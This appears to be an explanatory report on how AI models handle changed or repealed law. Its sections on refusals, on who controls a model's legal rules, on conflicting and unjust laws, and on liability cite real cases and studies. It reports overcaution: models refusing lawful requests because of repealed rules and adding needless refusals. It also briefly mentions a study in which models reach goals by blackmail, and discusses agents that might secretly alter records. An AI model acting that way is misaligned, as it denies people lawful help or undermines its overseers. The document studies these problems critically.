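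A model trained on text up to early 2022 would give the limit for abortions at Texas clinics as about six weeks. Since 25 August 2022, Texas has banned nearly all abortions, with an exception for medical emergencies. But the ban doesn't penalise the patient, and a Texan can travel to New Mexico, where abortion is legal. A model that refused to name a clinic in New Mexico because abortion is illegal in Texas would be applying the ban to conduct it doesn't cover.

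Arizona's abortion law has become less restrictive. When the state repealed its 1864 ban, a 15-week limit remained. In November 2024, voters amended the state constitution to include a right to abortion until the fetus is viable, and in March 2025 a court permanently blocked the 15-week limit. A model whose training data ends in the summer of 2024 might tell a patient who is 17 weeks pregnant that it can't help because the limit has passed. Under current law, she can still get an abortion in Arizona.

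### Intimate deepfakes

The Take It Down Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Many states already had such laws. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal, and must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request.

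Even before the Take It Down Act, a well-designed model refused to help publish intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent because of the harm, and it should still refuse. A model that had based its refusal only on federal criminal law would have had no reason to refuse before the act passed in May 2025, which is a good argument for training models to refuse harmful conduct because of the harm. The change in law matters more for people who ask for legitimate advice. A model relying on the old law would tell a victim that no federal criminal law covers deepfakes and that she should look at state law. It should now say that publishing the image may be a federal crime and that she can demand its removal within 48 hours.

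### What tests of refusals have found

Nobody seems to have measured how many refusals are based on outdated law. Studies of outdated law mostly score the answers models give, while studies of excessive refusal mostly use prompts that are harmless regardless of when they are asked.

The closest evidence comes from *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which tested models on 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. Most involved a rule that was unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or otherwise open to justified exceptions. Across 18 configurations of models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only 24.6 percent of responses to requests involving such rules gave usable help. Even when these requests involved no independently dangerous knowledge, 59.6 percent of responses gave no usable help. The models helped in 4.2 percent of cases when the rule was sound, so they did distinguish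 somewhat between good and bad rules.

Obsolete rules are one of the study's 34 kinds of defective rule, but its main results group them with other flaws of content, such as arbitrariness. An obsolete rule also still exists, so a model has a better excuse for refusing to help someone break it than for refusing because of a repealed rule, which no one can break. The figures therefore don't estimate how often models refuse because of repealed law.

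In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed before declining. Human reviewers thought the grading model overcounted such discussion, so the true share is probably lower. The result still suggests that a model could have information about the end of the sanctions on Tornado Cash and continue to refuse. Making models more permissive is not enough by itself, since Grok-4 helped with 58 percent of requests about defective rules but also with a third of those about sound ones.

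There is little evidence on whether models adjust when users explain their legal situation. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers. Adding a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court made three of the four refuse harmless prompts significantly more often. The models also had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme-court statement, Llama 3.1's refusals rose from 18.8 to 69.0 percent in English but only from 25.6 to 28.5 percent in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused less than 1 percent of the paragraphs with or without the statement.

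Telling a model the user's job is different from telling it what the law is, and larger models may behave differently. Other kinds of context seem to help. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken questions, and some models refused about half or more of the harmless questions. All the models refused less when they also received a written description of the background.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving a model the donor's question about Tornado Cash with the date stated as June 2023 and then as June 2026, with and without the Treasury's notice lifting the sanctions. They could do the same with a request to launder stolen coins. If the model's refusals follow the law, it would cite the sanctions to the donor only when the date given is 2023, and it would refuse the launderer every time. The psilocybin question could test for differences between places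 in the same way, with Colorado and Oregon replacing the two dates.

### Training on reasons

If the problem is that training examples leave out the legal basis for a refusal, developers could include it. An example might contain a refusal with the reason "because US sanctions imposed in August 2022 prohibit this", which would give the model a specific legal claim to check.

Work at Anthropic offers some indirect support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also had the model explain its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training it to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well with far less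 text, and the improvement carried over better to situations unlike the training examples. But Kutasov and colleagues did not study refusals based on law, and ethical principles don't expire on a particular date as sanctions can.

Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model trained to check the sanctions list before refusing a question about Tornado Cash might therefore still refuse the mushroom grower in Colorado without checking the current law. Developers would have to test other areas of law separately.

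### Should refusals change slowly?

There are decent reasons not to drop a refusal as soon as a law changes. The activity may still be harmful. When the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash, it said it was still deeply concerned about North Korean hacking and money laundering. Users may misstate the law, by mistake or on purpose, and the law may change back, as Oregon's did after three and a half years. Loosening refusals may also make a model less safe in general. Pattison and colleagues cite a study of 32 models in which those that scored higher on safety tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

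The first argument supports refusing only the harmful use. If the concern is laundering, the model can refuse to help launderers and still help the donor. A developer can keep a broader refusal as company policy, but the model should then stop telling users that the law requires it.

The worry about misstatements is stronger, but it is mainly a reason to check the law. As with a citator's flags, how sure the model should be before it helps depends on how bad each mistake would be. If helping with something still illegal is nine times as bad as refusing something lawful, the model should help only when the conduct is more than 90 percent likely to be lawful now. A stranger's word may not be enough, but the Treasury's notice normally would be. If the possible harm is so great that even an official notice wouldn't justify helping, the reason for refusing is the harm, and the repeal doesn't change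 it.

Slow updates also cause problems when conduct becomes illegal. A model that doesn't follow new law until its next training run would keep telling people in Oregon that they risk only a fine. A developer could reasonably have the model apply new prohibitions at once but require firmer evidence of a repeal, for example by waiting until a court ruling is final. That delay should have an end date, because otherwise the model could keep refusing lawful requests indefinitely.

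Users can help catch outdated refusals only if the model gives its reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, and 72 percent of them used the same sentence. Newer models explain their refusals more often. If a model tells a donor that it is refusing because Tornado Cash is under US sanctions, the donor can check the Treasury's list in a few minutes and find that Tornado Cash isn't on it.

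## Who decides which version of the law a deployed model follows

Lawmakers decide what the law is, but private companies control most of the steps between a new law and a model's answer. When the US Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash, for example, it couldn't change what chatbots told users about them. Somebody had to retrain the model, edit its instructions or give it the Treasury's notice to read.

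### From the gazette to the answer

The table follows the German change that lets a tenant object by email.

| Step | Who controls it | What they decide about section 574b |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | the German parliament | that text form is enough from 1 January 2025 |
| Publication | the gazette, then the editors of each database | when the full new wording appears, and with which dates |
| Training | the developer | whether the training text includes the new wording |
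| Written principles | the developer | whether the model should follow the law, and whose |
| System prompt and document collection | the operator | which country's law to use, and how often to refresh it |
| Question | the user | which dates, places and facts the model receives |
| Reading | nobody directly | how the model applies the words to an email |

An operator can unintentionally tell a model to follow a law that parliament has since changed. Suppose a property company wrote a system prompt in 2023 that tells its chatbot to insist on signed letters, and nobody updated it when parliament dropped that requirement. Whether the chatbot follows the prompt depends partly on how the model's developer ranks instructions.

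OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) gives "root" rules the highest authority. Only OpenAI writes these, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Most are prohibitions, including one on behaviour that could violate laws. OpenAI's system messages come next, then instructions from the operator (the business that builds the product, which OpenAI calls the "developer"), and then the user's. Retrieved documents have no authority by default.

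That last rule protects against web pages with hidden commands, but it also applies to statutes. The text of section 574b can only inform the model about the law, not instruct it to do anything. That information matters because OpenAI has a root rule about obeying the law.

The same document tells the model to disregard an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. A chatbot that had retrieved the new section 574b could therefore tell the tenant that an email is enough, despite the operator's 2023 prompt. Without retrieval, it would have little reason to suspect a mistake and would probably follow the outdated prompt. OpenAI also lets a later message override an earlier one of the same rank. Courts often give later statutes similar priority over earlier ones, but OpenAI's rule concerns the order of messages, so it doesn't help the model choose between two retrieved versions of a law.

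### What developers write about the law

Developers' principles refer to law in general terms. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to "comply with applicable laws", a phrase that doesn't specify which country's law applies, as of which date, or on whose interpretation. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI promised to be open with users of its own products when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local laws. It encouraged, but did not require, businesses that build on its models to do the same.

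These principles have versions too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026 that, among other things, removed outdated guidance. The reorganisation around five values followed ten weeks later. According to the notice in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the reorganisation clarifies how models should use judgment in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human direction and oversight.

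Anthropic relies more on judgment. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws, but to keep its conscience as a backstop in case the law changes for the worse. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says the constitution is not meant as "a rigid legal document". The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models, so a specialised model might follow somewhat different principles.

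Anthropic also has more specific guidelines, which can cover where to draw lines on legal advice. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that it is unclear which sources these guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another. Those details may matter more than the general principles to a user who wants to know why a model applies one version of a rule.

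### Agents designed to obey the law

Some legal scholars want the law itself to have a larger role. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for order it. The agents would otherwise remain loyal to those people. The proposal would put legal duties directly on agents without necessarily giving them rights.

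The main argument for using law instead of a developer's values is legitimacy. Elected legislatures make statutes, courts settle disputes about them, and people largely agree on which texts count as law. Ethics has no such procedure, and the staff of a few AI companies are a small and unrepresentative group. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect future agents to be able to track changes in the law. In the tests on Chinese and German law, current models often couldn't do this unaided, but they did much better with a database of legal texts marked with their dates.

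In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to methods of legal interpretation and to concepts such as an agent's duty of loyalty. They treat obedience to law as a minimum for safe AI and say developers should add other safeguards. One advantage, in their view, is that the alignment target updates "automatically" when legislatures amend or repeal laws.

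A change in the law does not automatically update the AI systems meant to follow it. German tenancy law changed across the country at midnight on 1 January 2025, but every deployed model kept the parameters it had the day before. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that developers must separately update both the legal material a system uses and the tests of its compliance.

The delays add up. Suppose a publisher takes 91 days to add an amendment, roughly the British site's target maximum, the operator copies the database every 30 days, and testing takes a week. In the worst case, the system is 128 days behind the gazette. The German act appeared in the gazette 64 days before most of it took effect, so a system with that delay would have given the wrong rule on emails for the first 64 days of 2025. An operator that could do everything within 64 days would never have been out of date on this point,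 but court rulings rarely give that much notice.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal workable. Spain already has entities without legal personality, such as investment funds, that have their own tax numbers and can be sued. Hernandez Delgado considers the technical side the weak point, because the proposal gives no technical reason why a model should be easier to align with law than with values. With either aim, a model might behave lawfully in tests and differently afterwards.

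This is a good objection to any claim that law is the easier target. It is a weaker objection to the argument from legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves warn that current training methods offer no strong guarantee of lawful behaviour.

Hernandez Delgado suggests that regulators could authorise an agent before deployment, as they do with investment funds, and review it again after any material retraining. But if each legal update requires retraining, and each retraining requires a review, waiting for review keeps the agent out of date for longer. This is a reason to keep the law in a database, which can be updated without changing the authorised model.

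Obeying the law also requires interpreting it. Hernandez Delgado argues that a system trained on the letter of the law may find ways to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose, and that one that follows the spirit needs the moral judgment that law was supposed to replace. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the same problem as a design choice, since someone has to decide whether an agent prioritizes a statute's text or its purpose.

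Human officials can read the same statute differently. The judges of the Federal Circuit split seven to four over whether a power to "regulate" imports allowed the 2025 tariffs. If one model had advised every importer, it could have given them all the same answer because of its default way of reading statutes.

Workshop participants also worried about perfect enforcement. People often resent full enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules, and legislatures pass some rules without expecting officials to apply them every time. Obsolete laws make the problem worse, because legislatures leave many of them unrepealed when nobody enforces them, and an agent that obeyed every law formally in force would give them effect again. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may not have to follow every law, and that avoiding murder matters far more than avoiding jaywalking.

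### "As it stands" or "as amended"

Legislatures have long faced a similar choice when one law refers to another. A static reference adopts the other text as it stands on a certain date, while a dynamic reference also adopts any later amendments.

American federal agencies use static references when they adopt outside technical standards. If a regulation adopts one edition of a fire code, later editions have no effect until the agency amends the regulation. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, by contrast, a British statute's reference to another enactment means that enactment as amended, unless the context shows otherwise.

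The usual objection to dynamic references is that they delegate lawmaking. Voters elect a legislature to make their laws, and a legislature that adopts another body's future texts lets that body make them instead. The US Supreme Court considered this objection in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). A 1948 federal act applied each state's criminal law, including later changes, to federal land within that state. Prosecutors charged a man under a Texas law passed in 1950 for acts on an air base there. The Court upheld the federal act, reasoning that Congress had deliberately chosen to follow state law. Justice Douglas dissented because he thought Congress had handed its own job to the states. Some state courts have been stricter about references to future federal law.

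An AI system's written rules can refer to the law statically or dynamically. For a static reference, an operator could write "a tenant's objection must be in text form, under the wording in force since 1 January 2025". Anyone can check that sentence, and testers know which rule they are testing, but it becomes wrong without warning at the next amendment. A dynamic reference, such as "apply section 574b as amended", doesn't need editing when the law changes. But if the model has no retrieval and its training text ends in mid-2024, "as amended" means "as amended by mid-2024" in practice, and nothing in the rule shows that date.

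According to Kolt and colleagues, Anthropic's first constitution, from 2023, included principles based on Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the 2026 version does not. If Apple had revised its terms, the 2023 principles would have stayed the same until Anthropic rewrote them.

The delegation objection applies whether a developer tells its model to follow "applicable laws" or a fixed list of laws. A rule to follow "applicable laws" lets every legislature in the world write part of the model's instructions, including legislatures that nobody freely elected. A fixed list avoids this, but the company then decides when a democratic change in the law takes effect for the people who use its model. The reply in *Sharpnack* only partly answers the objection, because a developer can withdraw the reference to outside laws but its users can't.

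"As amended" also doesn't specify a date. A model told to apply section 323 of the Commercial Code "as amended" may apply today's liability cap to the audit of March 2020, so the instruction itself would introduce newer-law bias. A better wording would be "apply the version that governs the facts, take it from this database, and state its dates". The operator could also set up an alert so that a person reviews each amendment before it takes effect.

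### Four places to put the decision

| Who decides | Speed | Legitimacy | Notice to users | Resistance to tampering | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | hours for a system message, often months for training | weak, as a private company that is often abroad | partial | good against outsiders, poor against the company itself | easy for a message, slower for training |
| Operator | hours | weak, though it knows its users' country | often none | moderate | easy |
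| Authenticated official feed | days to months | strongest for the wording | good | detects altered files, but not wrong or missing ones | good if it keeps old versions |
| The agent's own judgment | immediate | weakest | none in advance | poor, since false documents can sway it | easy for an answer, sometimes impossible for an action |

The fastest methods of updating a deployed model tend to give users the least notice. Lawfare points out that system prompts can change rapidly and that AI companies other than Anthropic keep theirs private. Someone who asked the same legal question on Monday and Friday could get different answers without learning that an instruction had changed.

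Developers benefit from being able to easily reverse the principles they set for a model. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early for Anthropic to make its constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and the document is at best a second draft. That seems right, but a constitution that is easy to amend also lets a company quietly change which laws its model respects. Publishing each change with its date would solve much of this problem and still allow quick corrections.

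Operators know the most about their users' situation, but they may benefit from the model following a particular version of the law. For example, a landlord's chatbot that still applies the old rule on signed letters could save the landlord some disputes, and a tenant would struggle to tell whether the landlord kept the old rule on purpose or neglected to update it.

An official feed would deliver each new legal text directly from the state, in a machine-readable format with a digital signature. It would be the most authoritative source for the wording, but it can't establish which country's law applies.

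The agent's own judgment is the riskiest of the four. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions and act on them. They consider having the agent predict how a court would rule instead, without counting on bribery, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. This ties the agent to a human authority, but courts never hear cases about many of the rules that bind governments. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and says the model should follow the chain of command rather than work out for itself what is good for people in general.

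In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects that AI agents will eventually draft, interpret and enforce law as well as be subject to it, so they may help shape the rules that govern them. Letting the same agents make the final decision on which version of the law applies would remove one more human check.

Dividing the decision seems better than giving all of it to one party. The official source can settle the law's wording and dates, the operator can choose which country's law applies and keep the agent's copy current, and the developer can set the general duty to obey the law and the exceptions to that duty. The agent then has to report anything that looks wrong, such as a system prompt that contradicts the statute.

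### Two countries and one order

Suppose an AI agent had been handling orders for the German subsidiary of an American company in November 2018 when an Iranian customer ordered a printing machine. The United States had left the Iran nuclear agreement that May, and from 5 November its sanctions again barred foreign companies owned by Americans from such sales. But on 7 August the EU had added these sanctions to its 1996 blocking regulation, which forbids EU companies to comply with them.

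Having the latest version of both laws would not help the agent, because both were in force. Kolt and colleagues list several locations that could determine whose law a system follows, including those of its servers, its developer, the business that deploys it and its users. Servers in Ireland would point to EU law, and a developer in California to American law. The subsidiary was subject to both, so relying on any one location would leave out one of its duties.

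The October 2025 Model Spec tells a model to default to inaction when two root principles conflict. This rule doesn't strictly cover a conflict between two national laws, which fall under a single principle, but it is the closest guidance the Spec offers. But Article 5 of the EU blocking regulation forbids complying with the American sanctions "actively or by deliberate omission", so an agent that left the order unanswered because of the sanctions would have been following American law and might have breached EU law.

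The agent should instead have told a person promptly and explained both rules. The company could then ask the US Treasury for a licence to make the sale, or ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. The Commission can give permission if defying the sanctions would seriously damage the company's interests. Neither the developer nor the agent can grant the licence or the permission. The operator can prepare for such cases by listing the countries whose laws bind it and naming the person who decides what to do when those laws conflict.

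### A judgment the government would not publish

In December 2015, Poland's parliament passed a law that required at least 13 of the 15 judges on the Constitutional Tribunal to hear most cases. On 9 March 2016, twelve judges held that the law was unconstitutional. The government replied that a judgment by only twelve judges was invalid under that same law, and refused to print the judgment in the official journal. Under the Polish constitution, the tribunal's judgments take effect on publication.

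In April 2016, the judges of Poland's Supreme Court resolved that other courts should respect the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings even without publication. Suppose a lawyer had asked an AI system that May whether a case before the tribunal needed 13 judges. A feed from the official journal would have contained the law setting that requirement but not the tribunal's judgment against it. Even if every file had a valid signature, an answer based on that feed would have matched the government's position.

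Governments from opposing political camps have disputed the tribunal's rulings. In 2018, the government printed the judgment with a note that the tribunal had issued it unlawfully. In 2024, a government of the opposing parties stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings, arguing that some of its judges had not been validly appointed.

None of the four parties in the table could legitimately have settled this. A foreign developer would have been taking a side in a constitutional crisis. A ministry that operated the system was a party to the dispute. An agent relying on its own judgment would have given one view to everyone who asked. The system would have done best to state what the law required, what the tribunal had held and why the government rejected that ruling, and to advise the lawyer to prepare for both outcomes. It would have needed the tribunal's website as a second source to give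 that answer. An operator can have software compare the two sources and alert a person when a judgment appears in only one.

In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to refuse to follow such an interpretation. They also worry that a single trial judge could change how all AI agents interpret a law at once. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country hear such disputes first. This would make the interpretation depend less on one judge, but it would do little when a government rejects the court's authority.

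### Unjust laws

A system that follows every change in the law will also follow a change for the worse. In September 1935, Germany banned marriages between Jews and other Germans, and the ban took effect within days. If AI agents with an automatic feed of new laws had run every registry office, they would all have applied the ban at once. Human officials mostly obeyed too, but a person can delay, warn someone or resign.

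Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections. If systems choose which laws to follow, the law no longer applies equally to everyone, and in practice whoever trained the system makes the choice. One proposed limit on that choice is international human rights law, which has more public authority than a company's list of values. But governments disagree about what many of those rights require, so the limit works best for the gravest abuses.

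OpenAI already has such a limit. Its October 2025 Model Spec rules out using its models for genocide, persecution or mass surveillance, with no exception when a government has made these legal. This is compatible with the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, who don't want law to be an agent's only constraint. An agent can refuse to break the law and also refuse to help carry out an atrocity that the law permits. Refusing to process the registry's forms would leave people to enforce or repeal the law. Secretly altering the records would go much further, and it would be hard to trust an agent that did so whenever it thought a law unjust.

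For laws that are harsh but not atrocious, an operator could have a person review any change that takes rights away before agents apply it. The review would give people time to object or go to court. But the operator would knowingly be running an out-of-date system in the meantime, so the review should have a deadline, and the system should tell users about the new law while the review is under way.

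## Who is liable when advice rests on superseded law

Developers, operators and users each control part of the legal information a model receives, so more than one of them may be to blame for outdated advice. A missed deadline is a good example, because the harm often cannot be undone.

Until 2023, most people injured by someone's negligence in Florida had four years to sue. A statute that took effect on 24 March 2023 cut this to two years for claims arising after that date. Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist in Tampa on 10 July 2023. In August she asks a chatbot how long she has to sue. The chatbot's training text ends in 2021 and it can't search, so it answers "four years". She sues in March 2026, and the court dismisses the claim because the deadline passed on 10 July 2025. If she had sued in time, she would have had a 60 percent chance of winning $200,000.

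To recover that money from someone else, she would normally have to prove four things:

- Duty: the law required that person to protect her from this kind of loss.
- Breach: they were less careful than they should have been.
- Causation: with the right date, she would have sued in time and won.
- Loss: the law compensates this kind of harm.

The defendant could defend the claim by pointing to a disclaimer or to the claimant's own carelessness. No court seems to have decided a claim for money lost through a model's outdated answer, so most of the relevant law comes from cases about human advisers, books and other kinds of software error.

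### Lawyers who rely on a model

The case is easiest if the cyclist hired a lawyer, who asked the chatbot and wrote down the wrong date, though looking up the current Florida statute takes minutes. Lawyers owe their clients competent work, and under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, they should keep up with changes in the law. The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) warns that relying on an AI tool without suitable checking can breach the duty of competence.

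Failing to look up the law was malpractice long before AI. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), a lawyer representing the wife in a divorce assumed that the husband's military pension belonged to him alone and did no research. The California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 award to the wife. A year later the same court partly overruled the decision's discussion of pensions, so a citator may flag the case, but it is still good law on the duty to do research.

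To decide causation, the court has to estimate how the trial would have ended if it had taken place. In most American states, a client who would probably have won recovers the full value of the claim, and one who would probably have lost gets nothing. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the cyclist would get the full $200,000. English courts usually value the lost chance instead, which would give her 0.6 × $200,000 = $120,000.

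Lawyers have a good defence if they made a reasonable judgement on an unsettled question, such as a circuit split, but that defence doesn't cover Florida's deadline, which was clear. The chatbot's mistake is also no defence against the client, though the lawyer may have a claim against the vendor. Citators can be wrong too, but a lawyer misled by one has a better excuse than a lawyer misled by a chatbot.

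Lawyers also owe duties of candour to the court. They must not knowingly misstate the law, and they must disclose binding authority against them that they know of and the other side has missed. These duties depend on knowledge, so an honest mistake doesn't breach them while the lawyer is unaware of it. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is stricter because it requires a reasonable inquiry before filing. In *Brown v. Lincoln Towing Service* (1988), a federal judge in Illinois sanctioned a lawyer for bringing a claim under a federal statute that had expired. Lawyers may still cite overruled law openly to argue that a court should return to it.

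Swidey argues that citations to superseded law are easier to miss than invented ones. They are also hard to excuse, because long before AI, lawyers had to check whether the authorities they cited were still good law.

### Businesses with a chatbot

The leading case on company chatbots is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

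The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. But small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and Air Canada had offered little evidence that it took care to make the chatbot accurate.

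Two later decisions reached different results. In February 2024, a court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service responsible after its software wrongly published that a company was about to lose its registration for lack of assets, even though no employee had been involved. In a case reported in January 2026, a court in Hangzhou, China, rejected a claim against the developer of a general chatbot. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise did not bind the company and that the company was liable only if it was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

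The Hangzhou developer was answering general questions about the world, while Air Canada was describing its own fares. A business chatbot that misstates a statute falls between these two cases. American courts have often treated a stranger's statement about the law as an opinion that people shouldn't rely on, but they make exceptions for speakers who claim special knowledge. An injury law firm whose website told the cyclist "four years" would therefore have a weak defense.

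If the chatbot belonged to the van company's insurer, she might not need damages. A court can stop defendants from relying on a deadline when their own conduct led the claimant to miss it. She would have to show that she reasonably relied on the chatbot and, in some courts, that the insurer had done more than make an innocent mistake about the law.

### Negligence and product claims against developers

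The cyclist's claim is harder to win if she used a general chatbot and sues its developer. Under a rule many American courts follow, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions is liable to the limited group it meant to guide, if they justifiably relied on the information. An injury claim is hardly a business transaction, and the users of a general chatbot are not a limited group.

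An old New York case is similar to hers. In 1920 the Dow Jones ticker, which printed news in brokers' offices, misreported a US Supreme Court ruling on whether stock dividends were taxable. An investor traded on the report, lost money, and sued. His suit, *Jaillet v. Cashman*, failed because the service owed him no more than a newspaper owes its readers, and New York's highest court affirmed the decision in 1923. A subscriber to a legal research tool has a stronger case if the provider promised current law.

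Disclaimers also help developers. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964), which opened the way for claims over careless statements in English law, the claimant lost because the bank had given its opinion "without responsibility". In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that its terms require users to verify output and that the journalist knew the statement was false. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of its warnings. That reasoning doesn't fully apply to the cyclist, who believed the chatbot and acted on its answer.

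She could instead argue that the chatbot is a defective product because its designer let it state deadlines without checking a current source. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product claim by two people who were poisoned after relying on a mushroom guide. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but said that aeronautical charts are different because they are more like tools. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled before a final ruling.

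Even if her chatbot is a product, American product liability law generally covers injury and property damage, but not financial loss alone. The pastor in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* doesn't face this obstacle because he alleges a physical injury. He claims that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

### Practising law without a licence

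American states bar people without a licence from practising law, and people who sell software can break these rules. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the sellers of a program that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law in California, because the program chose legal options for customers. Texas, by contrast, has had a statute since 1999 that exempts software carrying a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer.

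*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* may show how such rules apply to a general chatbot. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. According to the complaint that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed in Chicago on 4 March, her lawyer told her a year later that she could not reopen the case. She then turned to ChatGPT, which supported her doubts about that advice and helped her try anyway. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the insurer attributes 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case to ChatGPT's help. The insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

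OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit. In a filing quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), it argues that ChatGPT is "not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill. According to RTÉ, OpenAI also argues that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon replies that if ChatGPT is a tool, its maker is responsible for it.

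Kalish (2026) points out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Illinois has a 1917 statute against corporations providing legal services, which seems the obvious fit for the case. Nippon instead relies on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

A win for Nippon would help the cyclist only a little. Nippon was the user's opponent, and its complaint is about encouragement and drafting, not outdated law. A court could also find that there was unlicensed practice, which is a separate wrong, without awarding damages for giving the wrong date.

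Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* proposes treating Nippon's case as a product design case. On this view, a developer should build a system so that it can't cross from giving legal information into practicing law, regardless of its accuracy or disclaimers. The proposal, which isn't current law, fits Dela Torre's motions better than the cyclist's question, because the length of a statutory deadline is arguably just information.

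### The EU's new product rules

The EU will soon hold software makers liable without proof of fault, but this probably won't help people who only lose money. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, so a court in 2030 may still have to apply that repealed directive to a chatbot released in November 2026. A substantial modification after the start date can bring an older product under the new rules.

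The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product. A company that sells another firm's model under its own name counts as a manufacturer. Contract terms can't exclude liability to an injured person, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

The rules on missing updates seem well suited to outdated answers. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product's release. A statement of law that was true on release and became false later would fit that defence well. But the manufacturer loses the defence if the defect consists of a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and the product is still within its control. The developer of an online chatbot keeps control because it can update the chatbot at any time.

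The protection is narrower than it looks. The directive imposes no duty to provide updates, and its preamble explains this rule mainly in terms of cybersecurity. An older version isn't defective just because a better one exists. Most importantly, a defective product is one that is unsafe, not one that is merely less useful, and a wrong filing deadline doesn't endanger anyone's health or property in the ordinary sense.

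The directive also would not cover the cyclist's lost claim. It compensates individuals, but not companies, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of non-professional data, along with the financial consequences of these. Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such damage, does not trigger liability. A lawyer might argue that her lawsuit was property and that the chatbot destroyed it, but this is unlikely to work because the preamble explicitly excludes pure economic loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that lose their users' money.

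Outdated safety law is different because the damage can be a personal injury. If a factory relied on an outdated answer about lead in workers' blood, like the one Llama 3.1 gave, a worker could develop lead poisoning, and the missing update would directly concern safety.

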